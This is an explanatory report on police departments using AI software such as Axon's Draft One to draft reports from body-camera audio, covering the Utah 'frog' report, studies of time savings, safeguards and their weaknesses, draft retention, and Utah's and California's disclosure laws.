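# The Utah police report that said an officer turned into a frog

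## What was reported, and what a police report is for

On 19 December 2025 a Salt Lake City television station reported that an artificial intelligence (AI) program for writing police reports had produced one in which an officer in Heber City, Utah, turned into a frog. In the story, FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, Sgt. Rick Keel of the Heber City police said that the body camera and the report-writing software had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog Is Making* (2026) used archived copies to show that the station added the frog to the headline on 1 January 2026. The story then spread. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* retold it for a national audience on 7 January, and NDTV covered it in India in *AI-Generated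 Police Report Claims Officer Transformed Into Frog, Department Issues Clarification*.

A second account conflicts with this one. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), a local newspaper article on the same software trial, reports that Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, had already told his city council about a frog report in late October. He said it came from the police in West Jordan, another Utah city, and blamed "Harry Potter". Neither outlet printed the report, and no copy appears to be public, so everything known about the frog comes from Keel and Sever.

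### Who writes a police report, and who reads it

A police report is an officer's signed written account of an incident, usually written soon afterwards by the officer who handled the call. In August 2024 the Associated Press reported that Matt Gilmore, an Oklahoma City police sergeant, had spent nearly an hour searching for a group of suspects with his dog. Writing up a search like that normally took him another 30 to 45 minutes (Fortune, 2024). Keel said a report usually takes one to two hours. The criminologists Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, cite a study of 85 officers and 755 reports that found an average of nearly an hour per report.

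A police report's first readers work in the officer's own department. In Heber City, Sever told the Park Record, a supervisor has to check each report for completeness and accuracy after the officer signs it, and then sign it too. The report then goes to the records staff, who often send reports back. Supervisors also learn from reports when an officer does not know the limits of his powers, because police have to write down their reasons for a stop, a frisk or a search. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, takes this point from the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, and adds that having to write the reasons down reminds officers of those limits.

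Outside the department, the prosecutor reads the report to decide whether to bring charges, and which. It is also one of the first things the defence lawyer reads, and it later influences the plea offer and the sentence, as the law professor Mary Fan wrote in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told the Park Record that defence lawyers also check a report for signs of the writer's biases. Judges may see it within days of an arrest, when they decide whether the police had good enough grounds and whether to hold the suspect. *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (Lund, 2026) describes an Arizona case in which a judge released a drink-driving suspect at his first hearing because of an AI-assisted report. If a case comes to trial, months or years later, the officer rereads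 the report to refresh his or her memory before testifying.

Small details in a police report can have large legal effects. *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Green, 2025), a brief for elected prosecutors published by the group Fair and Just Prosecution, gives the example of a lawful traffic stop in which the officer sees contraband on top of the glove compartment. The contraband is in plain view, so the officer has grounds to act. If the report puts it inside the glove compartment, those grounds look much weaker, and a court may rule the search unlawful.

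Officers do not always write reports with care. Fan points out that reports on the same kind of case often sound alike, because officers reuse standard passages and change the names, the dates and a few other details. A fair judgement of the software has to compare its reports with these as well as with those that an attentive officer writes from scratch.

### Why the report matters when a recording exists

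A mistake in a police report can do harm even when a body camera on the officer's uniform has recorded sound and video of the encounter. Anyone who doubts the report can check the recording, but in most cases nobody has to. Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, in which the defendant admits a charge, often in return for a lighter charge or a shorter sentence. There is then no trial at which a lawyer could question the officer and play the footage.

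Almost every conviction in the federal courts comes from a guilty plea. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* covers 66,662 sentenced cases in fiscal year 2025, of which 65,099 (97.7%) were guilty pleas and 1,563 (2.3%) followed a trial. The trial rate varies with the seriousness of the crime. About a quarter of the murder cases went to trial, but only one of the 107 drug possession cases did. The figures leave out acquittals and dropped charges because they cover only cases that ended in a sentence.

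Most cases from a town police department go to state courts, for which no standard national figures exist. The Pew Research Center found that fewer than 3% of criminal cases in many state courts reached a jury in 2017, as The Hill's *90 percent of federal defendants plead guilty* reported. In Oregon in 2025, juries tried 742 felony cases, or 3.69% of the total, and judges sitting without a jury tried another 1.16%. The Oregon Judicial Department's *State Trial Courts Cases Tried Analysis* lists the remaining 95% as "other" without separating guilty pleas from other outcomes, so its figures are evidence that trials are rare but do not give an exact plea rate. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson writes in The Conversation that pleas settle more than 95% of cases, so an AI-written report may never be checked against what happened at the scene.

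Fradella and White conclude that the report is often the main account that decides a case. Stanley separates minor cases from serious ones. In a minor case, the prosecutor, defence lawyer and judge often have only the report and the defendant's version when they settle the charge, plea and sentence. In a serious case, there are witnesses and people examine the footage more closely, so the report has less influence, but a mistake that gets through can do far more damage.

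Recordings also go unwatched because investigators lack time. Guillaume Delepine told Axios that about 70% of investigators say they cannot review all the digital evidence they collect. He runs a start-up whose AI searches such evidence, so he has a commercial interest in the figure. David Ferguson, who doesn't sell such a product, expects defence lawyers to be short of time too. He told the Park Record that AI can make things up, so it would be unethical for a defence lawyer to take an AI-drafted report at face value. Lawyers would have to check basic details against the footage in more and more cases, and public defenders are already overworked.

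The report also matters because it can include what the camera misses, such as what an officer smelled or whether the officer sensed that a person was frightened or hostile. Stanley treats the officer's memory and the recording as separate pieces of evidence, each of which can reveal gaps in the other. He argues that when software writes the account from the recording, the court has only the recording and a summary of it, and that reading the summary may change what the officer remembers. How far this is true depends on how much of the text the officer writes. According to Fradella and White, officers trying out one such program in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves.

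### How a recording becomes a draft

A draft report is the text that the software produces before an officer edits and signs it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes some products that don't use a recording and instead have the officer type in the facts or answer the system's questions aloud. The two programs being tested in Heber City use body-camera recordings. Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, uses only the sound, and Code Four, from a start-up of the same name, uses both sound and video.

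Speech recognition software first transcribes the recorded speech. A language model, an AI system trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next, then turns the transcript into a narrative in the style of a police report. The officer reads the draft, corrects it, fills in what is missing and signs it.

A body camera's microphone records whatever sound reaches it, so a single transcript can hold the words of the officer, the suspect, a bystander, a police dispatcher and a television. Fortune reported that in Gilmore's case the program drew on all the sounds and radio chatter the microphone had caught. Some software tries to separate the speakers by marking which voice said which words, a step called speaker labelling, or diarization. This is hard when people interrupt each other or sound alike, and Green warns that software may merge two people's statements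 into one.

Mistakes in a draft fall into two groups that need different checks. A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the system's input supports. Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, found what looks like one in an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report, which placed an officer at the scene who had never been there. In a misattribution, the recording does contain the words, but the draft assigns them to the wrong person or treats them as events at the scene. Green describes a driver who refuses to let the police search her car while her passenger urges her to allow it. If the draft attributes the passenger's words to the driver, a court may find that she consented.

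It can be hard to tell from the report alone which of these has happened. The King County error would be a misattribution if the absent officer's name had come over the radio, but it is unclear from the prosecutors' account whether it had. An officer can find something a language model invented by carefully comparing the draft with the transcript, because no line in the transcript will match it. That comparison will not catch a misattribution, because the words are in the transcript, so the officer has to remember the scene or go back to the recording. The recording is also the only safeguard when the transcript itself is wrong, and Stanley notes that speech recognition also sometimes makes things up.

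If Keel's explanation is right, the software picked up the film's sound from the recording and wrote it into the report as part of the incident. The word "hallucinated" in Techdirt's headline suggests instead that the software made the frog up from nothing.

### Errors in drafts and errors in signed reports

An officer can correct an error in a draft report before anyone is charged, held or sentenced because of it. Once officers sign a report, they vouch for every sentence, including any the software wrote. Draft One's standard closing statement has the officer confirm that they reviewed the text in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy, though a department can reword the statement or switch it off. The Park Record adds that the program does not keep its original draft, so a reader who later finds a mistake cannot check whether the software or the officer introduced it.

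When King County's prosecutors explained why they would not accept AI-assisted reports, they predicted that an officer would tell a court that a report was accurate, turn out to be wrong, and be unable to show that the error was an oversight and not a lie. In a memo to the police, which Green cites, Chief Deputy Daniel Clark warned that certifying a report with factual errors could be "devastating" for the case. It could also put the officer on the office's Brady list, a record of officers whose word the courts may not be able to trust. The list is named after *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 Supreme Court decision that requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that helps the defence. Prosecutors may also have to disclose the error to defendants in that officer's later cases, even if it was an honest mistake.

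FOX 13 News did not say whether anyone signed the report that mentioned the frog. Keel told the station that this was when the department "learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports", which suggests that someone noticed the line in the draft. Any officer who read that far would have noticed the frog. King County's prosecutors were thinking of a less obvious error, an ordinary name in a long report, which a reviewing officer with a deadline could easily miss.

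## How software came to draft police reports from body-camera sound, 2024 to mid-2025

Axon makes the Taser and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras. It began trying out AI for police reports in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had a prototype early in 2023. Microsoft, whose cloud service runs the software, gives these dates in a promotional article, *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (2024). Several police departments tested the prototype, and Axon put the finished program, Draft One, on sale on 23 April 2024.

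Axon promoted Draft One mainly as a way to save time. In the launch announcement, Axon (2024) said that officers spent up to 40% of their working week, or 15 hours, on paperwork, and that trials of the program had saved about an hour a day. Sgt. Robert Younger of the Fort Collins police in Colorado reported that his department's testers spent 82% less time writing reports, and Axon and Microsoft kept repeating that figure. Many departments could not fill their vacancies, and Axon said that every eight officers who used the program would free up enough time for an extra eight-hour shift. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that software could take over at least half of a police department's workload. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* quotes a sergeant in Pima County, Arizona, who called that claim "absurd".

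### Why the program works from sound alone

Axon also experimented with software that describes what a body camera's video shows, but soon dropped it. Smith said some of the results were insensitive about the people in the footage, though not "overtly racist" (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024, *Cops are using AI to write reports*, the Associated Press article on the Oklahoma City trial).

Because Draft One does not use the video, it can describe a knife on a table or a driver's unsteady walk only if somebody mentions it. Officers in the first trials therefore began to narrate what they were seeing. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (14 May 2025 edition) advises officers to explain their observations and decisions aloud, to ask people questions, and to repeat the answers in noisy places, because the camera picks up its wearer's voice best.

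Noise was a known weakness from the start. Fort Collins police found that the program did not work well in the downtown bar district. According to Stanley, customers told IPVM, a trade publication on surveillance equipment, that it did worse with long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents, and when radio chatter or unrelated conversations broke in.

### From the recording to the records system

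When an officer stops recording, the camera sends the audio over the mobile phone network to Axon Evidence, Axon's online storage for police recordings. Speech recognition software transcribes it there. About five minutes later the officer can open Draft One, choose one or more recordings, and enter the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer also picks the draft's length, from about 200 words up to 600–800.

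Draft One then sends the transcript to a language model, which at launch was OpenAI's GPT-4, along with instructions written by Axon. An Axon executive described these instructions to prosecutors as a "law enforcement layer". They specify what a good police report looks like, what to include or leave out, and when to ask the officer for more information. Stanley argues that Axon should make the instructions public, because small changes in their wording can greatly change what a model writes. He gives the example of an instruction never to portray the officer as violating the Constitution. He has no evidence that Axon uses one, but a defendant who cannot see the instructions cannot rule that out.

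The model returns a first-person narrative, with bracketed prompts where the transcript lacks a detail the report needs. A reporter for Westword (2025), a Denver weekly, watched an officer in nearby Arvada take a mock stolen-vehicle report from an intern. The conversation lasted seven and a half minutes, and the draft was ready about five minutes after the officer docked his camera. Every paragraph ended with a prompt, such as one for the officer's observations of the parking lot.

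The officer can discard the draft or insert it into an editing window, where the recording and its transcript appear beside the text. After editing, the officer types his or her name under a statement that the text is accurate. If the department uses Axon's records software, the report then goes to a supervisor. Otherwise the officer pastes the text into another company's records system. Officers can also copy the draft 250 characters at a time, and the program doesn't require a signature until they have copied half of it.

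In the standard statement, the officer confirms that the text matches "my recollection of the reported events", which is awkward when the draft includes something the officer missed. Sgt. Matt Gilmore's draft in Oklahoma City, which took eight seconds, included another officer's remark about the colour of the suspects' car. Gilmore did not remember hearing it, but he called the draft "100% accurate", and the remark may well have been useful to investigators. Stanley describes a more troubling case, in which an officer who searched somebody without good grounds could find a justification in the draft, in words that the microphone picked up but the officer never heard.

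Stanley, whose December 2024 paper opposes AI-drafted reports altogether, suggests that officers could instead record a spoken account from memory and have software transcribe and tidy it, with the department keeping the recording. By May 2025 Draft One had a similar feature, which let officers generate a draft from dictation without body-camera footage if their department allowed it. But Axon keeps neither the dictation nor its transcript, so this version lacks the record Stanley wanted.

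### What "turning off the creativity" does

Axon responded to the fear of invented facts partly by pointing to a technical setting. Noah Spitzer-Williams, who manages its AI products, told the Associated Press that turning down a "creativity dial" helped the model stick to facts. In *AI revolution*, a report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, he said that Axon had "effectively turned off the creativity". He was almost certainly describing the setting engineers call temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

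A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "the suspects' car was" the model gives "red" a probability of 60%, "blue" 30% and "green" 10%. At a temperature of 1, the program uses those probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, so "red" rises to 78% and "green" falls to 2%. At temperatures near zero, the program picks "red" almost every time.

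If somebody on the recording said that the car was red, this stops the program from occasionally writing "green" by chance. But if nobody mentioned the colour and "red" is the model's best guess, the program will consistently write "red". Axon tries to prevent such guesses by instructing the model when to leave a prompt for the officer, but a model does not always follow its instructions.

A low temperature does not correct errors in the transcript either. According to studies that Stanley cites, speech recognition is much less accurate for African American Vernacular English and other dialects of Black English, and a language model may turn a misheard sentence into a fluent false one. Background speech can also cause errors. Spitzer-Williams told KSL that Axon had instructed the model to keep to "the facts of what's been captured on camera", but the camera also captures the sound of a film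 playing in the room.

### What the early tests measured

The first experiment on the time savings, described in *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), took place in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024. Ian Adams is a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, and Matt Barter works for the Manchester police. The researchers recruited 85 patrol officers and randomly assigned 42 to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video that taught them, among other things, to describe events aloud. For each of 755 reports, the researchers measured the minutes between when the officer opened a new report and when they sent it for review. They had registered their main analysis in advance, so they could not choose a more flattering one afterwards.

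The researchers found no statistically significant saving. Their main estimate was that Draft One cut the time by 29.7 minutes per report, with a standard error of 39.6 minutes. The 95% range runs from a saving of about 107 minutes to a loss of about 48, which is too wide to show whether the software saved time. The range is wide because of a few very long reports. Twenty-three of the 755 took four hours or more, and since the clock ran until the officer submitted the report, any interruption would have counted as writing time. The researchers had planned for a typical spread of 47 minutes between reports, but the actual spread was 519 minutes.

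An additional analysis, which the researchers had not registered in advance, is more informative because it uses the logarithm of the time, which gives less weight to a few enormous values. On that measure the Draft One group was about 2% faster, with a range from roughly 20% faster to 20% slower. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year, from before and after the program was introduced, found no significant effect either. The experiment could have missed a modest saving, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that AI "does not improve" writing speed is a little too strong. But the results are hard to reconcile with reports taking half as long in Manchester, let alone with a cut of 82%.

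Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many officers already fill in templates for common incidents, so they had less writing to save. Besides writing the narrative, officers also enter details of every witness, suspect and piece of property by hand. Draft One did not do this for them, so it could save time on the narrative without much reducing the total time spent on a report.

Axon's Spitzer-Williams objected, telling KSL that the study had not been peer reviewed and did not consider what officers said about the program. The first objection no longer applies, because the *Journal of Experimental Criminology* published Adams and colleagues' paper on 2 October 2024. Officers' impressions matter to a department deciding what to buy, but they are a poor substitute for measuring how long reports take. Those impressions were often enthusiastic. Ramon Ramirez, an officer in West Jordan, Utah,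 estimated that Draft One saved him 20 to 30 minutes per report. The police chief in Lafayette, Indiana, called it "incredibly popular".

Departments also published their own figures, several of which Axon (2025) listed in April. The Leon County Sheriff's Office reported that average writing time fell 61% over a 90-day trial, from 24.6 minutes to 9.46. Police in Campbell, California, reported a 50% cut, and Fort Collins reported 67%, fifteen percentage points less than a year earlier. The list gives no methods, so it is unclear whether the officers who used the program were already faster writers or had simpler cases. Leon County's starting figure is also less than half of Manchester's earlier average of 54.6 minutes, so the sheriff's office may have timed only the narrative, or its reports may be shorter.

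The police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One free for 90 days and decided in late 2024 not to continue. Deputy Chief Gina Burington told a committee of the city's Assembly that the department had hoped for significant time savings but had not found them (Early, 2024, *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*). Officers spent much of the time they saved checking the drafts, and had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud. Burington said that Anchorage might reconsider as the technology improved. Early gives no timings or number of officers, so the trial is weaker evidence than the Manchester experiment, though it comes from a customer with nothing to sell. Manchester also dropped the program in 2024, according to Techdirt.

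Anchorage's experience shows a conflict between Axon's promises that Draft One is fast and that officers carefully review its work. An officer can read a 500-word draft in a couple of minutes, but checking it against the recording can take far longer. Gilmore's search lasted nearly an hour, so playing back the full recording would have taken longer than he normally spent writing such a report.

Axon had also tested the quality of reports. For its *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024), 24 experts in policing, criminal law and equity rated 120 reports, half of which had started as Draft One drafts that officers edited before submitting. The experts did not know which reports these were. They gave the Draft One reports significantly higher marks for terminology and coherence, but the differences in completeness, neutrality and objectivity were not statistically significant. The experts did not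 rate accuracy, so a well-written report containing a false statement could have scored highly.

In another test, Axon changed only the suspect's race in 382 sample transcripts and found no significant difference in the drafts' completeness, word choice or consistency with the transcript. The test is useful evidence about the language model, but it started from written transcripts, so it could not detect the unequal speech recognition that worried Stanley.

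### The safeguards and who controls them

Axon built several features into Draft One to make officers check the draft or to keep the program out of serious cases, but police departments control most of them.

| Safeguard | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketed prompts | The officer must replace or delete each prompt before submitting the report | Axon; always on |
| Minimum editing | The officer must change 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words, or gets a reminder to do so | Department; optional |
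| Error-insertion setting | Adds absurd sentences that the officer must find and remove | Department; optional |
| Sign-off | The officer types his or her name under a statement of accuracy | Axon requires it; the department can change the wording |
| Disclosure text | Puts a notice of AI use at the start or end of the report | Department; optional |
| Limits by type of case | Blocks drafts for chosen incidents, levels of charge or arrests | Department; excludes felonies and arrests until it changes the setting |

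An officer could meet the 10% editing minimum without checking any facts, because deleting or moving words counts towards it. An officer can also delete a bracketed prompt without supplying the missing detail.

The error-insertion setting is a more direct test of whether anyone has read the draft. In one example from Axon's guide, an international spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. A sentence about an officer turning into a frog would fit among the guide's examples, although Keel blamed a film for the one in Utah. Catching an inserted error shows that an officer read far enough to notice nonsense, but the same officer might still miss a wrong street name. Smith said that feedback on the setting was "not-great" and that most agencies would not use it.

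Departments also lifted the limits on using the program for serious cases. Oklahoma City followed its prosecutors' advice and at first used Draft One only for minor incidents without an arrest, while Lafayette and Fort Collins allowed it for any kind of case. According to Stanley, Axon executives said publicly that most of the agencies then using the program used it for all incidents. Where a limit remains, it depends on what the officer enters. According to Axon's guide, if the program blocks a request, the officer can change the incident details and try again, and the log will show this.

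On at least three occasions, a bug also let officers bypass the safeguards meant to stop them from submitting a draft unread. Axon told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about the bug in emails later obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

Readers outside the department depend on the disclosure text, since the officer's sign-off is otherwise visible only in Axon's logs. Many departments trying Draft One did not disclose its use, according to a *Mother Jones* investigation covered in Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025). Without disclosure, a prosecutor or defence lawyer would have no reason to ask which parts of a report software had written.

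### What happens to the first draft

If they did ask, there was usually no way to find out. Until late 2025, Draft One did not keep the model's original text. When an officer pasted the edited version into another company's records system and closed the browser tab, the draft disappeared. If the department used Axon's records software, Axon stored the report the officer submitted but not the model's draft.

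"We don't store the original draft and that's by design," an Axon product manager said in a recorded discussion, because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. He was referring to the duty to hand over evidence to the defence. A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF, which published its investigation in July 2025, rejects the comparison because Axon's system produces the text that the officer then changes, whereas an officer using a word processor is the only author. EFF has the better argument, because a mistake in a Draft One report could have come from the software or the officer, a question that doesn't arise when the officer wrote everything.

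Stanley also describes a legal risk for the police, because it was unclear whether *Brady v. Maryland* required prosecutors to disclose the first draft. If a court decided that it did, prosecutors would have nothing to hand over, and defendants might get charges dismissed or challenge earlier convictions.

Axon instead kept an audit trail, a log of actions. It records who requested a draft, from which recordings, and what the officer entered about the incident, the charge and any arrest. It also records whether the officer added dictation, when they signed the statement, and any change to the department's settings. It contains none of the draft's text, so it can prove that somebody used the program but not what the program wrote.

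EFF also complained that a department could not produce a list of all the officers who had used Draft One. That complaint seems to have been out of date when EFF's report appeared, because Axon's May 2025 guide explains how to export such a list from Axon Evidence. It was harder to find the police reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which requires a disclosure in every AI-assisted report, searched for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The Lafayette police, who required no disclosure, told EFF that they could not make a list. When the Frederick police struggled with a similar request from a journalist, Axon sent them the data from its own internal tracking, according to EFF's guide to requesting such records.

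Without the first drafts, a department could not count how many errors its officers caught and how many they missed. In the Utah case, if Draft One wrote the line about the frog and an officer then deleted it, the program would have kept no copy.

In July 2025, California's legislature was considering SB 524, a bill that would make police keep the first draft for as long as the final report. EFF pointed out that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply. Axon has since added an option, announced for December 2025, that saves the model's original text before the officer edits it (*Draft One User Guide*, 2026). Axon says it did this to support new laws of this kind. The option is off by default, so a department has to turn it on before it can compare a signed report with the original draft.

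## Utah's disclosure law and the trial in Heber City, 2025

The police in West Jordan, a suburb of Salt Lake City, tried Draft One well before Heber City did. In late 2024 or early 2025, partway through the department's 90-day trial, KSL watched a demonstration there. Sgt. Andrew Hercules played a member of the public reporting a crime to Officer Ramon Ramirez, and within minutes Ramirez had a draft to edit. Ramirez said the program had become better at imitating his writing style, which, if true, would make it harder for readers to tell his sentences from the software's.

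KSL also surveyed Utah's 25 largest police agencies and found that, besides West Jordan, the police in South Jordan, West Valley and Provo were testing Draft One, and five other agencies were considering AI for their reports. The survey must predate 18 February 2025, when The Salt Lake Tribune reported that Provo had finished its trial.

Sim Gill, the district attorney of Salt Lake County, which includes West Jordan, told KSL that he accepted these reports "at this initial stage" because an officer has reviewed and edited the text by the time it reaches him. He also said that a police report is not itself evidence, and that lawyers can check it against the evidence behind it, such as body-camera footage. He also cited the disclaimer in the reports, which lets both the prosecutor and the defence know that software helped to write them.

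King County's prosecutors refused such reports and had less faith in the officer's review. Gill's point about evidence is a good one for cases that go to trial, but most cases do not. His last reason depended on each department's own rules, because Utah did not yet require a disclaimer.

In its policy manual of 5 February 2025, the West Jordan Police Department (2025) told officers to treat AI-generated text only as a draft, check its facts against independent sources, and state in the final document that AI had helped produce it. The manual also forbids using AI "to rationalize a law enforcement decision". This addresses Stanley's worry that an officer who searched somebody without good grounds might find a justification in the draft. But the manual says that officers "should" check the facts and disclose the use of AI, and it describes its provisions in general as guidelines.

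### What S.B. 180 requires

Stephanie Pitcher, a Democratic state senator and former prosecutor, began thinking about a disclosure law in the summer of 2024. She told the Tribune that she knew of no Utah department using AI to write reports at the time, but wanted to "get ahead of it instead of playing catch up". Over the following months she learned that several were using Draft One. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah lawmaker wants police to disclose when they use artificial intelligence* quotes her describing the bill as "minimum standards" for police use of AI.

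The Senate judiciary committee recommended the bill by six votes to none on 10 February 2025, according to the Utah State Senate's *Corrected Committee Report* (2025). The full Senate passed it nine days later, and the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 23 of the 29 senators in favour. The law took effect on 7 May 2025.

The final text of the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), usually called S.B. 180, requires every police department to have a policy on generative AI, which creates content such as text or images. The policy must list the programs employees may use and for which tasks, explain the importance of reviewing what the software produces, and warn that violations may lead to discipline.

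S.B. 180 also requires any police report or other police record created wholly or partly with generative AI to contain a disclaimer that it includes AI-generated content. The record's author must certify that he or she has "read and reviewed the report or record for accuracy".

An officer can meet the second requirement without replaying the recording, because the law does not define a review. Comparing the draft with memory would probably be enough. The disclaimer does not have to name the program or mark the sentences the program wrote. The only penalty in the law is discipline by the head of the department, and no provision covers how a court should treat a report that lacks the disclaimer or the certification.

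Draft One's standard closing statement nearly meets both requirements, but it arguably falls short of the disclaimer that Utah requires because it refers only to "Draft One by Axon" and does not mention artificial intelligence. A defendant who had never heard of the product might not realize what the statement meant. Since May 2025, a Utah department that switches the statement off has had to add its own disclaimer and certification.

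A disclaimer also lets the police find AI-assisted reports by keyword, as EFF reported from Palm Beach County. S.B. 180 doesn't specify the wording, so this search will work reliably only if a department uses the same phrase every time.

The law changed the policies departments buy as well as the reports they write. Lexipol, a company that supplies manuals to police departments, provided both West Jordan's policy and the Utah Motor Vehicle Enforcement Division's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), which is dated seven weeks after S.B. 180 took effect. The two are nearly identical, but the division's staff "shall" include both a disclaimer and a certification, while West Jordan's officers "should" include a statement. The newer policy cites the law as section 53-25-902, its current number in the Utah Code's *Use of generative artificial intelligence by law enforcement* (2025).

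### No duty to keep the draft

S.B. 180 does not require police to keep the software's first draft. Utah was the only state that made police disclose AI drafting until 10 October 2025, when California's governor signed SB 524, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, a guide for police leaders by Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026), explains that California's law goes considerably further.

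| | Utah, from 7 May 2025 | California, from 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI use | Required | Required; must name the program and say whether it wrote all or part of the report |
| Author's statement | Has read and reviewed the report for accuracy | Has reviewed the report, and its facts are true and correct |
| First draft | No duty to keep it | Department must keep it |
| Log of who used AI, and with which recordings | No duty to keep one | Department must keep one |
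| Supplier's use of police data | No rule | Restricted to the department's purposes or a court order |

Draft One already kept the kind of log that California requires, so the important difference for its users was whether the first draft had to be kept. In 2025 a Utah officer could comply with S.B. 180 without keeping a copy of what the software had written. Axon has a new option to save the original text, but Utah does not require departments to turn it on.

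While the bill was before the Senate, EFF called it a necessary step but warned that a disclaimer would not be enough. It worried that software might take a figure of speech literally, which could change the meaning of a report on a tense traffic stop, and that an officer caught in a lie could blame the software. A disclaimer may make that excuse more believable, since it confirms that software wrote some of the text. The certification makes the officer responsible for all of the text, though only the original draft could show whether the excuse was true.

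### Utah's police disagreed about the software

The Tribune found police divided over whether to use AI for reports. West Jordan and South Jordan were still using Draft One in February 2025. Hercules said he understood it had been "incredibly useful", and Provo's spokeswoman, Janna-Lee Holland, said officers in its trial reported saving a lot of time. Salt Lake City police had explored such software but were not using any.

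Sgt. Raymond Ormond of the Utah County Sheriff's Office, who had 20 years in law enforcement, wanted to type "every letter of every word" of any report he would have to testify was his. He also understood that his county's rules on personal information would not allow AI-written reports. Tyler Clancy, a Provo police officer and Republican state representative, chose not to use Draft One during his department's trial. He acknowledged that some colleagues liked it and that he had not noticed their reports getting worse.

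There was much less disagreement about the bill itself. Clancy supported it and said that what Pitcher was asking of the police was "not difficult". Provo, South Jordan and West Jordan all told the Tribune that their policies already largely matched it. This helps explain why the bill passed so easily, but it also means the departments known to use the software had to change little.

Pitcher's first version required each department's policy to set out clear disciplinary sanctions for violations. After feedback from the Utah Law Enforcement Legislative Committee, she softened this to a warning that a violation "may result in administrative disciplinary action", which leaves the decision to the police chief or sheriff.

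### The trial in Heber City

S.B. 180 had been in force for about six months when police in Heber City, a town in the mountains southeast of Salt Lake City, began free two-month trials of Draft One and Code Four. The Park Record interviewed Sgt. Josh Weishar on 10 November 2025, about a week into the trials, and reported that they would expire in January.

FOX 13 News reported that the department began testing Code Four in December. This trial may have started later than Draft One's, because Code Four's co-founder George Cheng demonstrated the product in Heber City shortly before Thanksgiving. But FOX 13 News also expected the trial to end in January, and a two-month trial that began in December would have run into February.

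The department gave Draft One to selected weekday officers and Code Four to weekend officers. This was a poor way to compare the programs, because the two groups were made up of different officers who probably handled different kinds of calls. Weishar, for example, had used only Draft One. The department relied on officers' own accounts of how much time they saved. Sgt. Rick Keel told FOX 13 News that he was saving six to eight hours a week. Chief Parker Sever quoted another sergeant who said he had finished a report in eight minutes that would have taken him an hour.

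Both programs let the officer choose how detailed the draft should be and could handle conversations in English and Spanish. Code Four also used the video, so it could potentially describe things that a Draft One user would have to say aloud. It could also track people's tone and sentiment, according to FOX 13 News. When Keel staged a traffic stop for the station, Code Four produced a fairly normal report with timestamps, though it still needed corrections. The timestamps should help an officer find the part of the recording to check a sentence against.

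Weishar liked the amount of detail in Draft One's reports. He said an officer writing from memory would put down the key facts and leave out much of the rest. Sever added that an officer who was ten reports behind might write less, while the software would keep to the same level of detail. The extra detail helps investigators and lawyers, but officers are least able to check from memory the details they would have forgotten, so a more detailed draft needs more checking against the recording.

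When Weishar finished with a draft, he copied it into the department's database and submitted it like any other report. The officers kept writing their end-of-shift summaries without AI. Weishar compared Draft One to a "brand new car" and said that most of his colleagues were "awestruck". Enthusiasm in the first week of a trial is weak evidence of whether officers will still read the drafts carefully a year later.

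### What the two programs would cost

Sever estimated that Draft One would cost Heber City about $30,000 a year and Code Four between $6,000 and $8,000. Code Four charged $30 per officer per month, or $360 a year. At that price, $6,000 to $8,000 would pay for about 17 to 22 officers.

If the $30,000 for Draft One covered the same number of officers, the price would be roughly $110 to $150 per officer per month, about four or five times Code Four's. Cheng put Axon's price at up to $400 per officer per month because of add-ons such as extra video storage and processing. At that price, Heber City's $30,000 would cover about six officers. Cheng was trying to win customers from Axon, and his figure seems to include services beyond report writing, so Sever's estimate is a better guide to what Heber City would have paid.

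Sever needed the city council's approval to spend $30,000 a year, but Code Four was cheap enough for him to buy on his own authority. By December the department was leaning towards Code Four, because it cost less and wrote more comprehensive reports. The department could therefore have adopted AI-written reports permanently without a vote by the city's elected representatives, and S.B. 180 does not require one. Sever said the only thing that might delay a purchase was the budget cycle.

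### Summit County used the error-insertion setting

The sheriff's office in neighbouring Summit County ran a more cautious trial of Draft One and decided not to buy it. Six patrol deputies used it for 90 days, but not for major incidents or any that might lead to a felony charge. The office also turned on the setting that inserts obvious errors, which deputies had to find and remove before they could finish a report.

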